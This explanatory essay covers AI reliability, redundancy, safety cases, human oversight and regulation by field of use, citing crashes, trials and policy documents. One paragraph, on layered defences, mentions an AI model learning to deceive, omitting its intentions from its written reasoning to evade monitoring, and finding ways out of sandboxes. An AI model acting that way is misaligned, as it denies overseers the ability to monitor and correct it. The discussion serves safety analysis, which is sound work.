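The bridges and toasters that Marcus and Davis mentioned to InfoQ illustrate several engineering methods. Designers add a safety margin by making a bridge stronger than its expected load requires. A toaster can have a fail-safe, such as a fuse that cuts the current if the toaster overheats. Engineers also check that a design meets its specification, and maintenance crews look for wear once the product is in use.

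Safety engineering can limit the damage from brittleness without removing its cause, but some of its methods transfer poorly to neural networks. Building a bridge to hold more than its expected load provides a useful margin because a bridge that holds ten tonnes will normally hold nine. Neural networks have no simple scale of difficulty on which to leave such a margin. One of the experiments in Marcus's 2018 critique showed that a network that recognises a clean stop sign may read a lightly defaced one as a speed limit sign. Engineers can still build a margin into the rest of the system, for instance by making a car drive slowly enough to stop even if it recognises an obstacle late.

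Fail-safes need a safe state to return to. A car may be able to pull over, and a medical program can refer an uncertain case to a doctor. These responses depend on detecting the fault, but a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

Maintenance matters because a model's accuracy can fall without any change in the model. Google Flu Trends, which estimated the spread of influenza from web searches, worked well at first but badly missed the peak of the 2013 season. Marcus used this example to argue that deep learning works best in a stable world. A maintenance engineer would also conclude that someone should keep comparing predictions with medical records and withdraw the system when the two diverge.

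### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Redundancy means providing a second component that can do the job if the first fails. Suppose two systems each miss a pedestrian once in a thousand cases, and their failures are independent. The chance that both miss the same pedestrian is:

*0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001*

Together they fail once in a million cases, so two mediocre components can make a very reliable pair. The calculation breaks down if they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose that one failure in ten has a cause that affects both systems, such as an unusual situation missing from the data that trained them. The chance of a joint failure becomes:

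*0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001*

This is about one in ten thousand, a hundred times worse. If all the failures of the two systems have shared causes, the second system adds no protection.

Programs developed separately do not necessarily fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested for independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. The programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

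Modern language models often learn from overlapping collections of web text, which is another source of shared mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Using a second model to check the first therefore gives less protection than one would expect from their separate error rates.

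Redundancy works better when the components are of different kinds. The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 was a Volvo with automatic emergency braking, which Uber had switched off while its computer was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber's software detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that it made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The Volvo system might have failed too, but a different company had built it for a narrower job, so it had a better chance of catching the mistake.

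OpenAI adopted a similar principle after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes several layers of protection, including training models to behave as intended, monitoring them, and running them in sandboxes (isolated computing environments). Some of these layers could fail together. A model that has learned to deceive has defeated the training, and if it leaves its intentions out of its written reasoning, it is also harder to monitor. A sandbox doesn't rely on the model's honesty, but a more capable model may be better at finding a way out. OpenAI has its strongest models attack the sandboxes to find gaps.

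### Safety cases and incident records

A safety case brings such measures together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer of a driverless car might claim that it will not hit people crossing a city street by day. The developer would divide this into smaller claims, such as that the car detects people in time, can brake in time, and stops safely if a sensor fails. Each would need evidence, such as road tests or measurements of the brakes. A reviewer can then reject a particular claim or ask about conditions the case does not cover, such as dusk.

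Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The main step for self-driving vehicles came in April 2020, when Underwriters Laboratories, an American organisation known for testing household appliances, published UL 4600. This voluntary standard requires a safety case but doesn't prescribe a particular sensor or number of test miles. It lists hazards that developers must consider and calls for them to keep checking their assumptions after launch. Aurora, a driverless truck company, completed a safety case before beginning driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025.

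Safety cases have a serious weakness, because the people who write them usually want the product approved. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all fourteen people on board. An official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who wrote the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and missed the dangers that led to the fire.

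Records of past failures can help reviewers challenge such assumptions. The AI Incident Database, which opened to the public in 2020 and was modelled on aviation's incident reporting, collects reports of harm involving AI. A designer can use it to see whether similar products have failed. Aviation investigators have flight recorders and confidential reports from pilots, but much of the database's evidence comes from the press, so it over-represents failures that make news. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from it without also knowing how often people used each system.

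Safety cases reached general-purpose AI later. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers of the most advanced ("frontier") models should be able to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still called the debate about such cases "nascent".

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning could continue. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and receives rewards for good results. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star", so the company did not claim to have reached the standard of aviation or nuclear power.

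The details resemble older safety engineering. As a fail-safe, the training run pauses automatically if nobody responds to a priority alert in time. Someone from another team must look for holes in the argument and write a dissenting report, a sensible precaution against the Nimrod problem. According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, the senior reviewers include the chief scientist and the head of safety, and each can veto the run. If someone discovers a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, a plan to pause all affected runs takes effect. OpenAI also wanted public reports after serious incidents and tamper-proof records of what its agents do, which investigators could use much like a flight recorder.

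However, all the reviewers with a veto work for OpenAI. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, notes that the guidelines did not cover deployment. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

### Why engineering spread slowly

Much of this remedy needed no scientific breakthrough. A company could have appointed a dissenting reviewer or kept tamper-proof records in 2019, but producing evidence for the safety case was harder. Marcus cited a 2015 talk by the machine learning researcher Léon Bottou, who said that aircraft designers build complex systems from simpler parts whose performance they can guarantee. Machine learning offered no comparable guarantees. In 2014, a team at Google had described the same difficulty as a kind of debt, because developers can quickly make a system that works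 in limited circumstances but then struggle to ensure that it works in others.

Driverless vehicles were an easier starting point for safety cases than chatbots, because a driverless truck has a stated use and an obvious kind of accident to prevent. A single chatbot may write poems, give medical advice and run commands on a company's computers, and its developer may replace it within months. A safety case for "anything a user asks" would have to cover too many hazards to be convincing.

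Competition made the problem worse, because precautions take time and money, and a rival that skips them can release its product sooner. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that in December 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common safety standards so that more careful companies would not be at a disadvantage. They wanted developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before any model crossed a set level of capability. OpenAI had an interest in making this argument, since it had recently accepted delays of its own, but companies do have an incentive to skip precautions. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were also planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

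Altman and Brockman did not specify who would enforce the limits. They suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But OpenAI calculated its published perplexity values with internal code, and outsiders could not verify them.

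## Keeping people in charge of decisions

Reviewers in OpenAI's safety process check the work of other employees, but the critics more often wanted a person to check the machine itself. Broussard proposed the broadest version of this. In a review of *Artificial Unintelligence*, Heath (2021) summarises Broussard's argument that humans and computers are more effective working together, each doing what they do best, than either is alone.

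Fry similarly told Worrall (2018), in *Computers tell us who to date, who to jail*, that she wanted a partnership of humans and machines that "exploits each other's strengths as much as possible". The title of Aeon's *Algorithms are sensitive. People are specific. We should exploit their respective strengths*, which presents a lecture she gave in 2018, indicates which strengths she meant. A sensitive test finds nearly all the real cases, and a specific one rarely raises a false alarm. In cancer diagnosis, an algorithm could mark every patch on a biopsy slide that might be a tumour, and a pathologist could then dismiss the harmless ones.

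People often call any such arrangement a "human in the loop", but the phrase covers several different jobs:

- approving each decision, as when a programmer confirms every command before a coding agent runs it;
- monitoring with power to intervene, as when someone sits behind the wheel of a self-driving test car;
- deciding with machine advice, as when a judge sees a risk score before passing sentence;
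- reviewing afterwards, as when an auditor samples last month's benefit decisions and corrects the wrong ones.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses a common shorthand in which a person who approves each decision is "in" the loop, one who monitors and handles exceptions is "on" it, and one who sets objectives and reviews overall performance is "over" it. Approving each decision can stop any error but takes the most labour. Later review takes less, but by then a fault has already harmed its first victims.

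### What a human check depends on

These arrangements work only if the person can recognise the machine's errors, pays attention, has enough time, and has the authority to overrule it. Psychologists had doubted that the first three conditions would be met long before the critics wrote. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) examined chemical plants and similar processes where a computer ran normal operations and a human operator had to take over when something went wrong.

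The operator's first difficulty is recognising errors. A company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, nobody can follow its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether the results seem acceptable, using the same judgement that the company had considered inadequate.

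She was equally pessimistic about attention, because experiments had shown that even highly motivated people can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a written log to stay attentive, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators who controlled a plant by hand would arrive up to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone who must suddenly take over from a computer has no time to prepare. Skills also fade without practice, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a beginner by the time an emergency occurs.

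Later cases show how employers can leave a person formally in charge of a decision without the time or authority to make it. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had used a system that picked out claims for denial, and had rejected more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. The same year, the health news site STAT reported that a subsidiary of UnitedHealth had told staff to keep patients' stays in rehabilitation within 1% of the length an algorithm predicted. An employee with that target may be free to disagree with the algorithm only occasionally.

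### The conflict with the overtrust diagnosis

If people trust machines too much, as the critics said, a human check relies on the same faulty judgment. Fry's own example is Christopher Drew Brooks, a 19-year-old from Virginia who was convicted of the statutory rape of a 14-year-old girl. An algorithm rated him likely to reoffend, largely because he was young. Fry pointed out that if he had been 36, and so 22 years older than the girl, it would have rated him a low risk, although the crime would have been worse. She said one would hope that a judge would see the flaw and overrule the algorithm, but the judge increased his sentence. She concluded that algorithms shouldn't have power without a human thinking about the context, although a human was already in charge in this case.

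Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own evidence or judgement. In a flight-simulation experiment that Linda Skitka and colleagues published in 1999, people followed automated recommendations that they would not have made themselves, and they cross-checked their instruments less when automation was present. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI-suggested labels. They were less likely to correct a wrong label when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Laziness and trust therefore both contribute to the bias, and an employer can reduce the effect of laziness by making corrections easy.

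Not every study finds that people defer to machines in particular. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) ran three experiments on public decisions in the Netherlands, the last with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants followed an algorithm's advice no more than the same advice from a human expert. This is evidence against a special faith in computers, but it does little to show that human checks are reliable, since people may also accept a colleague's bad advice.

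Human review works better against some kinds of error than others. Anyone looking at a photograph of an empty green field can tell that it contains no sheep, so a person is a good safeguard against the strange mistakes that Shane collected. Judging whether a stranger will commit another crime is much harder, and a person is a far weaker safeguard when a machine's mistakes are plausible.

Bainbridge also objected to giving humans and machines the work each does best. Engineers had been drawing up lists of these strengths since the 1950s, but she thought the lists were no longer enough because they ignored how humans and machines would work together. Automation takes away the easy parts of a job, which can make the remaining parts harder. A driver who rarely drives, for instance, takes the wheel only in an emergency. Forty years later, in *Humans in the Loop*, the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski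 and Price (2023) named the same mistake in law the "MABA-MABA trap", after lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". They advise regulating the human and machine together as one system, with problems of its own.

### When a reviewer adds errors

A reviewer can make a system less accurate even while catching most of its mistakes. Suppose a system handles 10,000 cases and gets 200 (2%) wrong. A reviewer checks every case and corrects 60% of the errors, leaving 80. But the reviewer also wrongly overturns 3% of the 9,800 correct outputs, adding 294 errors. The total rises to 374, an error rate of 3.74%.

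The reviewer breaks even when the errors removed equal the errors added. If *r* is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer overturns, this happens when:

*0.98 × r = 0.60 × 0.02*

*r = 0.012 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 0.012*

The reviewer therefore helps only if they overturn fewer than about 1.2% of the system's correct outputs. If the system improves until it errs in 0.2% of cases, this limit falls to about 0.12%. For a system that is wrong a fifth of the time, the limit is 15%.

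This calculation counts all errors equally, which is often unreasonable. In the example, the reviewer adds about two and a half errors for each one removed. That could still be worthwhile in cancer screening, where a missed tumour may kill the patient and a false alarm usually leads to another scan.

Wrong overrides are a concern. Green (2021), a study of policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, reviewed research showing that people both accept bad advice and reject good advice. In an experiment that Green published with Yiling Chen in 2019, participants read about criminal defendants and predicted whether they would be rearrested or miss their court dates. Participants' predictions were worse than an algorithm's, even when they saw its risk score. Seeing the score also led them to raise their estimates more for black defendants than for white ones, a bias that did not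 come from the algorithm alone.

### Drivers who watch the car drive

In March 2018, an automated Uber car struck and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, even though it had a trained operator whose main job was to watch the road and take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the operator streamed a video on her phone throughout the trip and looked down for nearly a third of the trip. Earlier, on the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break.

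The last six seconds show how much the car's design relied on her:

1. About 5.6 seconds before the impact, the car's sensors detected Herzberg. The operator looked down at about the same time.
2. With 1.2 seconds left, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed it to hold back emergency braking for one second in case of a false alarm, which also gave the operator time to take over.
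3. With about one second left, the operator looked up.
4. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

The NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond, and would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe. They named the operator's failure to monitor the car as the probable cause, but they also blamed Uber for poor supervision. The company had cameras facing its operators but rarely looked at the recordings. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew from two people to one, which left the operator with some extra work on a screen and nobody to remind her of her duties.

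The crash supports Bainbridge's general argument, but not her half-hour limit. The car had been driving itself for only 19 minutes, and the video was already playing when the trip began. The investigators called this a typical effect of automation complacency, the lax monitoring that develops when a system seldom fails. Uber's test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Reliability weakened the human check, which counts against the hope that better machines will make supervision easier.

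Ordinary drivers have had the same difficulty with Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed but needs the driver's constant attention. In 2016 a Tesla hit a truck in Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver, and in January 2018 another hit a parked fire engine in Culver City, California. The NTSB attributed both crashes partly to inattention and overreliance on the automation. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to find better ways of sensing whether drivers were paying attention. Tesla's cars mainly checked for pressure on the steering wheel, which a driver can apply while looking elsewhere. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States to add stronger warnings, and the following April regulators opened an inquiry into whether the recall had been enough.

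Responsibility for such crashes tends to fall on the person nearest to them. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has called people in this position "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, and an operator with little control over an automated system may similarly absorb the blame and protect the company that built it. Insurance Journal (2019) reported that Arizona prosecutors had found Uber not criminally liable, while the chairman of the safety board described the collision as "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Elish's description only partly fits this case, because the operator could probably have prevented the death by watching the road. But it does explain how a human check can shield a company from blame even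 when it doesn't keep the public safe.

### Whether people and machines do better together

Researchers have often tested Broussard's claim that people and AI together do better than either alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experiments that measured the performance of people, AI and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone. The loss was small but fairly clear, at 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

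The average combines gains and losses. Adding the AI improved people's results where they were better than the AI, but adding people made the results worse where the AI was better. The losses came mainly from decisions, such as classifying an image, while combinations did better at creating content such as text. The combination usually beat people working alone, so the study gives no reason to take AI away from someone who must make the decision anyway.

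This partly supports Broussard, who was writing about machines she considered less capable than people, the condition under which combining the two works. But her remedy becomes less useful as machines improve, unless people also get better at knowing when not to intervene. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a newer analysis that adds studies as they appear, found a larger loss, of 0.35 standard deviations, among experiments that also measured AI alone. AI agents chose the studies and extracted the results with minimal human involvement, so selection mistakes could have affected the figure.

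Medical experiments show several ways that combining human judgment with AI can fail. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
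|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Expertise helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made them wrong far more often than a marketable product's would be, so the study measures how doctors respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

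Doctors can also make too little use of good advice, a mistake Fry had warned of too. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. Written cases favour the model, however, because somebody has already questioned the patient and chosen the relevant facts.

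A trial in real clinics was more reassuring. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, researchers looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments, but could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors who had used the chatbot from those of doctors who had not. This suggests that the doctors still made their own decisions, though it doesn't show what they would have done if the chatbot had been wrong.

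A study by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) also supports Bainbridge's warning about fading skills. It followed experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the drop. If the doctors' skill did decline, they also became less able to notice the AI's mistakes.

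### Training, design and selective review

One answer to these findings from supporters of human oversight is to train the overseers, who may trust machines less blindly once they know how the machines fail. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that doctors benefit more from language models when they receive training in AI. But training did not prevent automation bias in a 2025 trial by Ihsan Qazi and colleagues in Pakistan. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of instruction that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Those who received correct advice scored about 85%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half the cases scored about 73%.

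Bainbridge recommended practice over instruction. Operators could control the plant by hand for part of each shift, or rehearse general strategies on a simulator, since nobody can simulate a fault they haven't foreseen. She noted that the most successful automated systems may need the largest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice at work.

Better interfaces can help people recognise errors. After her treatment for breast cancer, Broussard tested an open-source cancer-detection program on her own mammograms. She told Vo, in *An AI Diagnosed Her with Breast Cancer*, that the program found the cancer. But it only circled an area of concern and gave a score between zero and one, which was not the percentage chance that the area was malignant. One woman's scans can't establish a program's accuracy, especially when she already knows the diagnosis, but her test shows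 how little information a doctor might have when deciding whether to disagree with the program.

*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that adding explanations to a machine's answers does not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. In a more promising design, people make their own decision before they see the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that such methods reduced overreliance more than explanations did, though users liked them less.

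Selective review has the strongest evidence behind it. Suppose the system in the earlier example flags 5% of its 10,000 cases as doubtful, and these 500 cases contain 120 of its 200 errors. The same reviewer checks only the flagged cases. Catching 60% of the 120 errors removes 72, and wrongly overturning 3% of the 380 correct outputs adds about 11. The total falls from 200 errors to about 139, or 1.39% of all cases, while the reviewer checks only a twentieth of them. The result depends on how well the system flags its errors, because nobody reviews the 80 that it did not flag.

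A large Swedish trial of breast screening applied a similar principle. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. For half of about 106,000 women, an AI system first scored each scan for risk, then two radiologists read the scans with the highest risk and one read the rest. The radiologists also saw the system's marks on suspicious areas. Kristina Lång and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 29% more cancers in this group, with 44% fewer readings and a similar rate of false alarms. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers found between screenings were no more common in this group than in the group with two readers. This is close to the partnership Fry had described. It worked in a setting where a person still read every scan and the system's job was narrow and measurable.

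### Human oversight as a legal requirement

Lawmakers adopted human oversight more readily than the evidence justified. Green examined 41 policies and found three main approaches: some restricted decisions made solely by machines, others emphasised that officials could overrule an algorithm, and a third group required human involvement to be "meaningful". Organisations can try to avoid the first kind of rule by adding a person who approves everything. The EU's Court of Justice limited this tactic in December 2023, when it ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

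Green's deeper objection was that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to avoid responsibility for the harm. He proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm at all and to produce evidence that their form of oversight works. The public would then review and approve the plan. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, found that a person in the loop was still becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy.

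The most detailed requirement is Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers high-risk systems, though its duties do not yet apply. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces to a watch list, two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

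Article 14 names automation bias and requires that overseers can "remain aware" of it, which is unusual in a law and directly addresses the critics' diagnosis. However, the trial with trained doctors suggests that awareness is a weak defence. The article also sets no limit on how many cases one person may handle. According to the Ford School (2025), Green told the Financial Times that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. A system can satisfy the requirement for oversight without anyone measuring how many errors its overseers catch.

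In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre reported an experiment in which 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow a system that discriminated as one designed to be fair. All of them had authority to overrule the system, but a person who sees one application at a time may have no way to notice a pattern of discrimination. An auditor who compares thousands of decisions afterwards is better placed to find it, which is a reason to use audits as well as human approval.

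### Approval prompts and the volume of work

Coding agents have made human approval part of everyday office work. By default, an agent such as Claude Code stops before it edits a file or runs a risky command, shows the user the proposed action, and waits for the user to approve or reject it. A long task can produce dozens of these requests, and users may begin to approve them without reading them, which developers call approval fatigue.

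Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission requests. The figure alone doesn't prove approval fatigue, because most requests may have been harmless. Researchers would have to insert harmful requests and count how many users refuse to tell careful approval from careless approval. Still, Anthropic treated fatigue as a real problem. It had already introduced a sandbox that restricts which files and websites an agent can reach, and reported that this cut permission requests by 84% in its own use. It then added a mode in which another AI model decides which actions are safe enough to run without asking the user.

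Users have also changed how they supervise AI agents as they gain experience. Anthropic found that new users let the agent run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by monitoring its work instead of approving each action. Monitoring saves time but relies on sustained attention, which Bainbridge thought was the hardest condition for people to meet.

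The volume of work adds to the pressure. If a programmer can carefully review 300 lines of code an hour, an agent that writes 6,000 lines in a day creates 20 hours of reviewing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) argues that the quantity of work may overwhelm human oversight long before AI produces work that experts can't understand. It quotes Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It also quotes the AI researcher Daniel Selsam's remark that he barely looks at raw code any more. A company facing this bottleneck can slow the agent down, hire more reviewers, or review less, and competition favours reviewing less.

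Reviewing less may also leave fewer people able to review well. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin published a randomised experiment in 2026 in which 52 software developers learned an unfamiliar programming library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a test of what they had learned, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was widest on questions about finding faults in code, a skill reviewers need. The experiment covered a single short task.

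Bainbridge had proposed that when a person must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should work by methods and at a speed the person can follow, even if this is less efficient. Coding agents sell largely because they are faster than people, so their makers have a strong reason not to meet this condition.

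## Regulating AI by field of use

Competition gives companies a reason to review less of what their AI systems do, and several critics concluded that governments would have to change that incentive. Most proposals from the period relied on domain regulation, in which the regulator for each field, such as medicine or road traffic, sets the rules for AI in that field. The alternative is horizontal regulation, in which one law covers AI in all fields.

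A licensing agency for algorithms would examine a system before it reaches the public and could forbid its sale. Liability law instead lets people sue for damages after a system has harmed them, so it prevents harm only if developers expect to have to pay.

### Proposals from people who thought AI unreliable

Ben Shneiderman, a University of Maryland computer scientist known for his work on user interfaces, treated a driverless-car crash as a warning in *The dangers of faulty, biased, or malicious algorithms requires independent oversight* (2016). He worried that vital services had come to depend on unpredictable techniques such as deep learning. In the slides for a London lecture, *Algorithmic Accountability* (2017), he listed three kinds of oversight. Experts would review plans for a system. Inspectors would monitor the system continuously, as the Federal Reserve does with banks. Investigators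 would study its failures, as the National Transportation Safety Board does with crashes.

Quartz's *A pioneering computer scientist wants algorithms to be regulated like cars, banks, and drugs* reported that he called the new body a National Algorithm Safety Board. He expected less from new liability rules. In Science Friday's *Can You Hold an Algorithm Accountable?*, he said his lawyer friends thought existing liability law was probably good enough if people applied it. In his slides, he opposed "hold harmless" contracts, in which a customer agrees not to hold the vendor responsible.

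Andrew Tutt, a lawyer at the US Department of Justice writing in a personal capacity, went further in *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017). He wanted a federal agency to approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms before anyone could sell them. A developer of self-driving software might have to show that the software was as safe per mile as a typical vehicle driven in 2012. The agency could also approve software for highways only and punish a company that marketed it for city streets.

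Tutt shared the critics' diagnosis. His main example was IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but answered "Toronto" to a question in the category "U.S. Cities". IBM's engineers suggested several explanations but didn't know which was right, and they had no easy way to prevent similar mistakes. Tutt expected such failures to become common, because the value of machine learning is that nobody has to write out the steps the program follows.

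Fry used the same comparison with medicine to argue for a drug-style regulator. She told Nautilus that anyone can recognise a poison that kills overnight, but subtler harms need expert analysis, and the average person can't be expected to inspect an algorithm's code. She also rejected a professional code of conduct as a substitute for government. Her regulator would protect companies' intellectual property by letting developers show their methods to officials without revealing them to competitors. Marcus and Davis shared the diagnosis, but their call for regulation in InfoQ was a single sentence that named no agency and did not choose between rules for each field and rules for all AI.

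### Similar remedies from people with other worries

Stanford University's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published a report by seventeen researchers in September 2016. Its policy chapter, available as *AI Policy, Now and in the Future (Annotated)* (2021), described American regulation of AI as sector-specific. The FDA oversaw AI in medical devices, the Federal Aviation Administration oversaw drones, and financial regulators oversaw automated trading. The panel mainly wanted governments to hire more technical experts. It feared that officials without enough training would either block a useful product or take the industry's word that a dangerous one was safe.

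The panel expected AI to make mistakes, but it was more worried than the critics about rules that would stifle innovation. AI100's *Guidelines for the Future* cites a study of privacy law in five countries. In that study, detailed rules in Spain and France led companies to focus on avoiding fines, while broader duties in Germany and the United States, backed by transparency requirements and real enforcement, led companies to build up their own privacy staff.

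Oren Etzioni, a member of the panel who ran the Allen Institute for AI, wrote *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?* (Issues in Science and Technology) with the sociologist Amitai Etzioni. They endorsed the panel's view that regulating AI in general would be "misguided", because AI has no clear definition and its risks differ between fields. Oren Etzioni then offered three rules in a 2017 newspaper article, reprinted as The Community Voice's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (2017):

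- an AI system must obey all the laws that apply to its human operator;
- it must disclose that it is not human;
- it must not keep or reveal confidential information without approval from the source.

Etzioni worried more about weapons, jobs and privacy than about incompetence. His rules would cover every AI system, so they are less sector-specific than his argument. But the rule about obeying the law preserves differences between fields, because a car would have to follow traffic law and a trading program securities law. He added that "My A.I. did it" should not excuse illegal behaviour. A Canadian tribunal applied much the same principle in 2024, after Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal made the airline pay.

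Whittaker, Crawford and colleagues (2018) made the clearest case for regulating AI by field of use in *AI Now Report 2018*, written for AI Now, a research institute at New York University. They were mainly concerned that powerful companies and governments could use AI without answering to the people it affected, but like the critics of unreliable AI, they also objected to untested systems and hype. They wanted existing agencies to gain powers to audit and monitor AI, and argued that a national AI safety body would lack the necessary knowledge of health, education, criminal justice and welfare.

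Whittaker and colleagues also asked consumer agencies to apply truth-in-advertising law to AI. The Federal Trade Commission later did so. In 2024, DoNotPay, which had advertised a "robot lawyer", agreed to pay $193,000 after the commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the product performed as well as a human lawyer. This remedy was well suited to the critics' complaint that AI was overhyped, and it required no new agency or definition of AI.

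### Why judge a system by its use

The argument for domain regulation is that sector regulators should judge AI systems because the harm a system can do depends on its use, and these regulators understand the uses. The first premise is easy to accept, since software that mistakes one person for another causes little harm when it tags holiday photographs and a great deal when it identifies suspects.

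Tutt objected that separate agencies could regulate the same algorithm differently. For example, the same software might one day drive a car and fly an aeroplane. But different rules could be an advantage, since a car that detects a fault may be able to stop at the roadside, while an aeroplane has to keep flying. His stronger objection was that ten agencies would compete for the same few specialists, and a lesson one agency learned might not reach the others.

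The AI100 panel identified a related difficulty with software that developers build from other companies' general-purpose components. Holding every component to the standards for medical equipment would be impractical, but allowing untested components in medical equipment would be dangerous. A regulator can avoid part of this problem by requiring the manufacturer to prove that the finished product works as a whole.

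These objections support central expertise more than central control. Tutt preferred to give a new agency the final say, but he allowed that it would be useful even if other agencies kept the main responsibility for their own fields. AI Now's proposal is compatible with this weaker version, in which a central body lends specialists to the agencies that make the decisions.

However, knowledge of a field doesn't guarantee good oversight. Whittaker and colleagues cited the FAA as a model in December 2018, between the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes that killed 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control program that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down. The FAA knew aviation well, but it had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees.

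Domain regulation addresses the diagnosis about commercial incentives. Suppose a test would cost a company $1 million and prevent $5 million of expected harm to other people. Under liability law, the company's expected saving from running the test is:

*expected saving = harm prevented × chance of having to pay for it*

If victims could prove their case only one time in ten, testing would save the company $500,000, and it would do better to skip the test. Tutt objects to relying on lawsuits for this reason, because opaque software makes it harder to prove what went wrong. A regulator can remove the company's choice by requiring the test before sale. The test shows only whether the system works. If the system fails, the regulator can keep it off the market, but someone still has to work out how to build a better one.

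### A chatbot that gives medical advice

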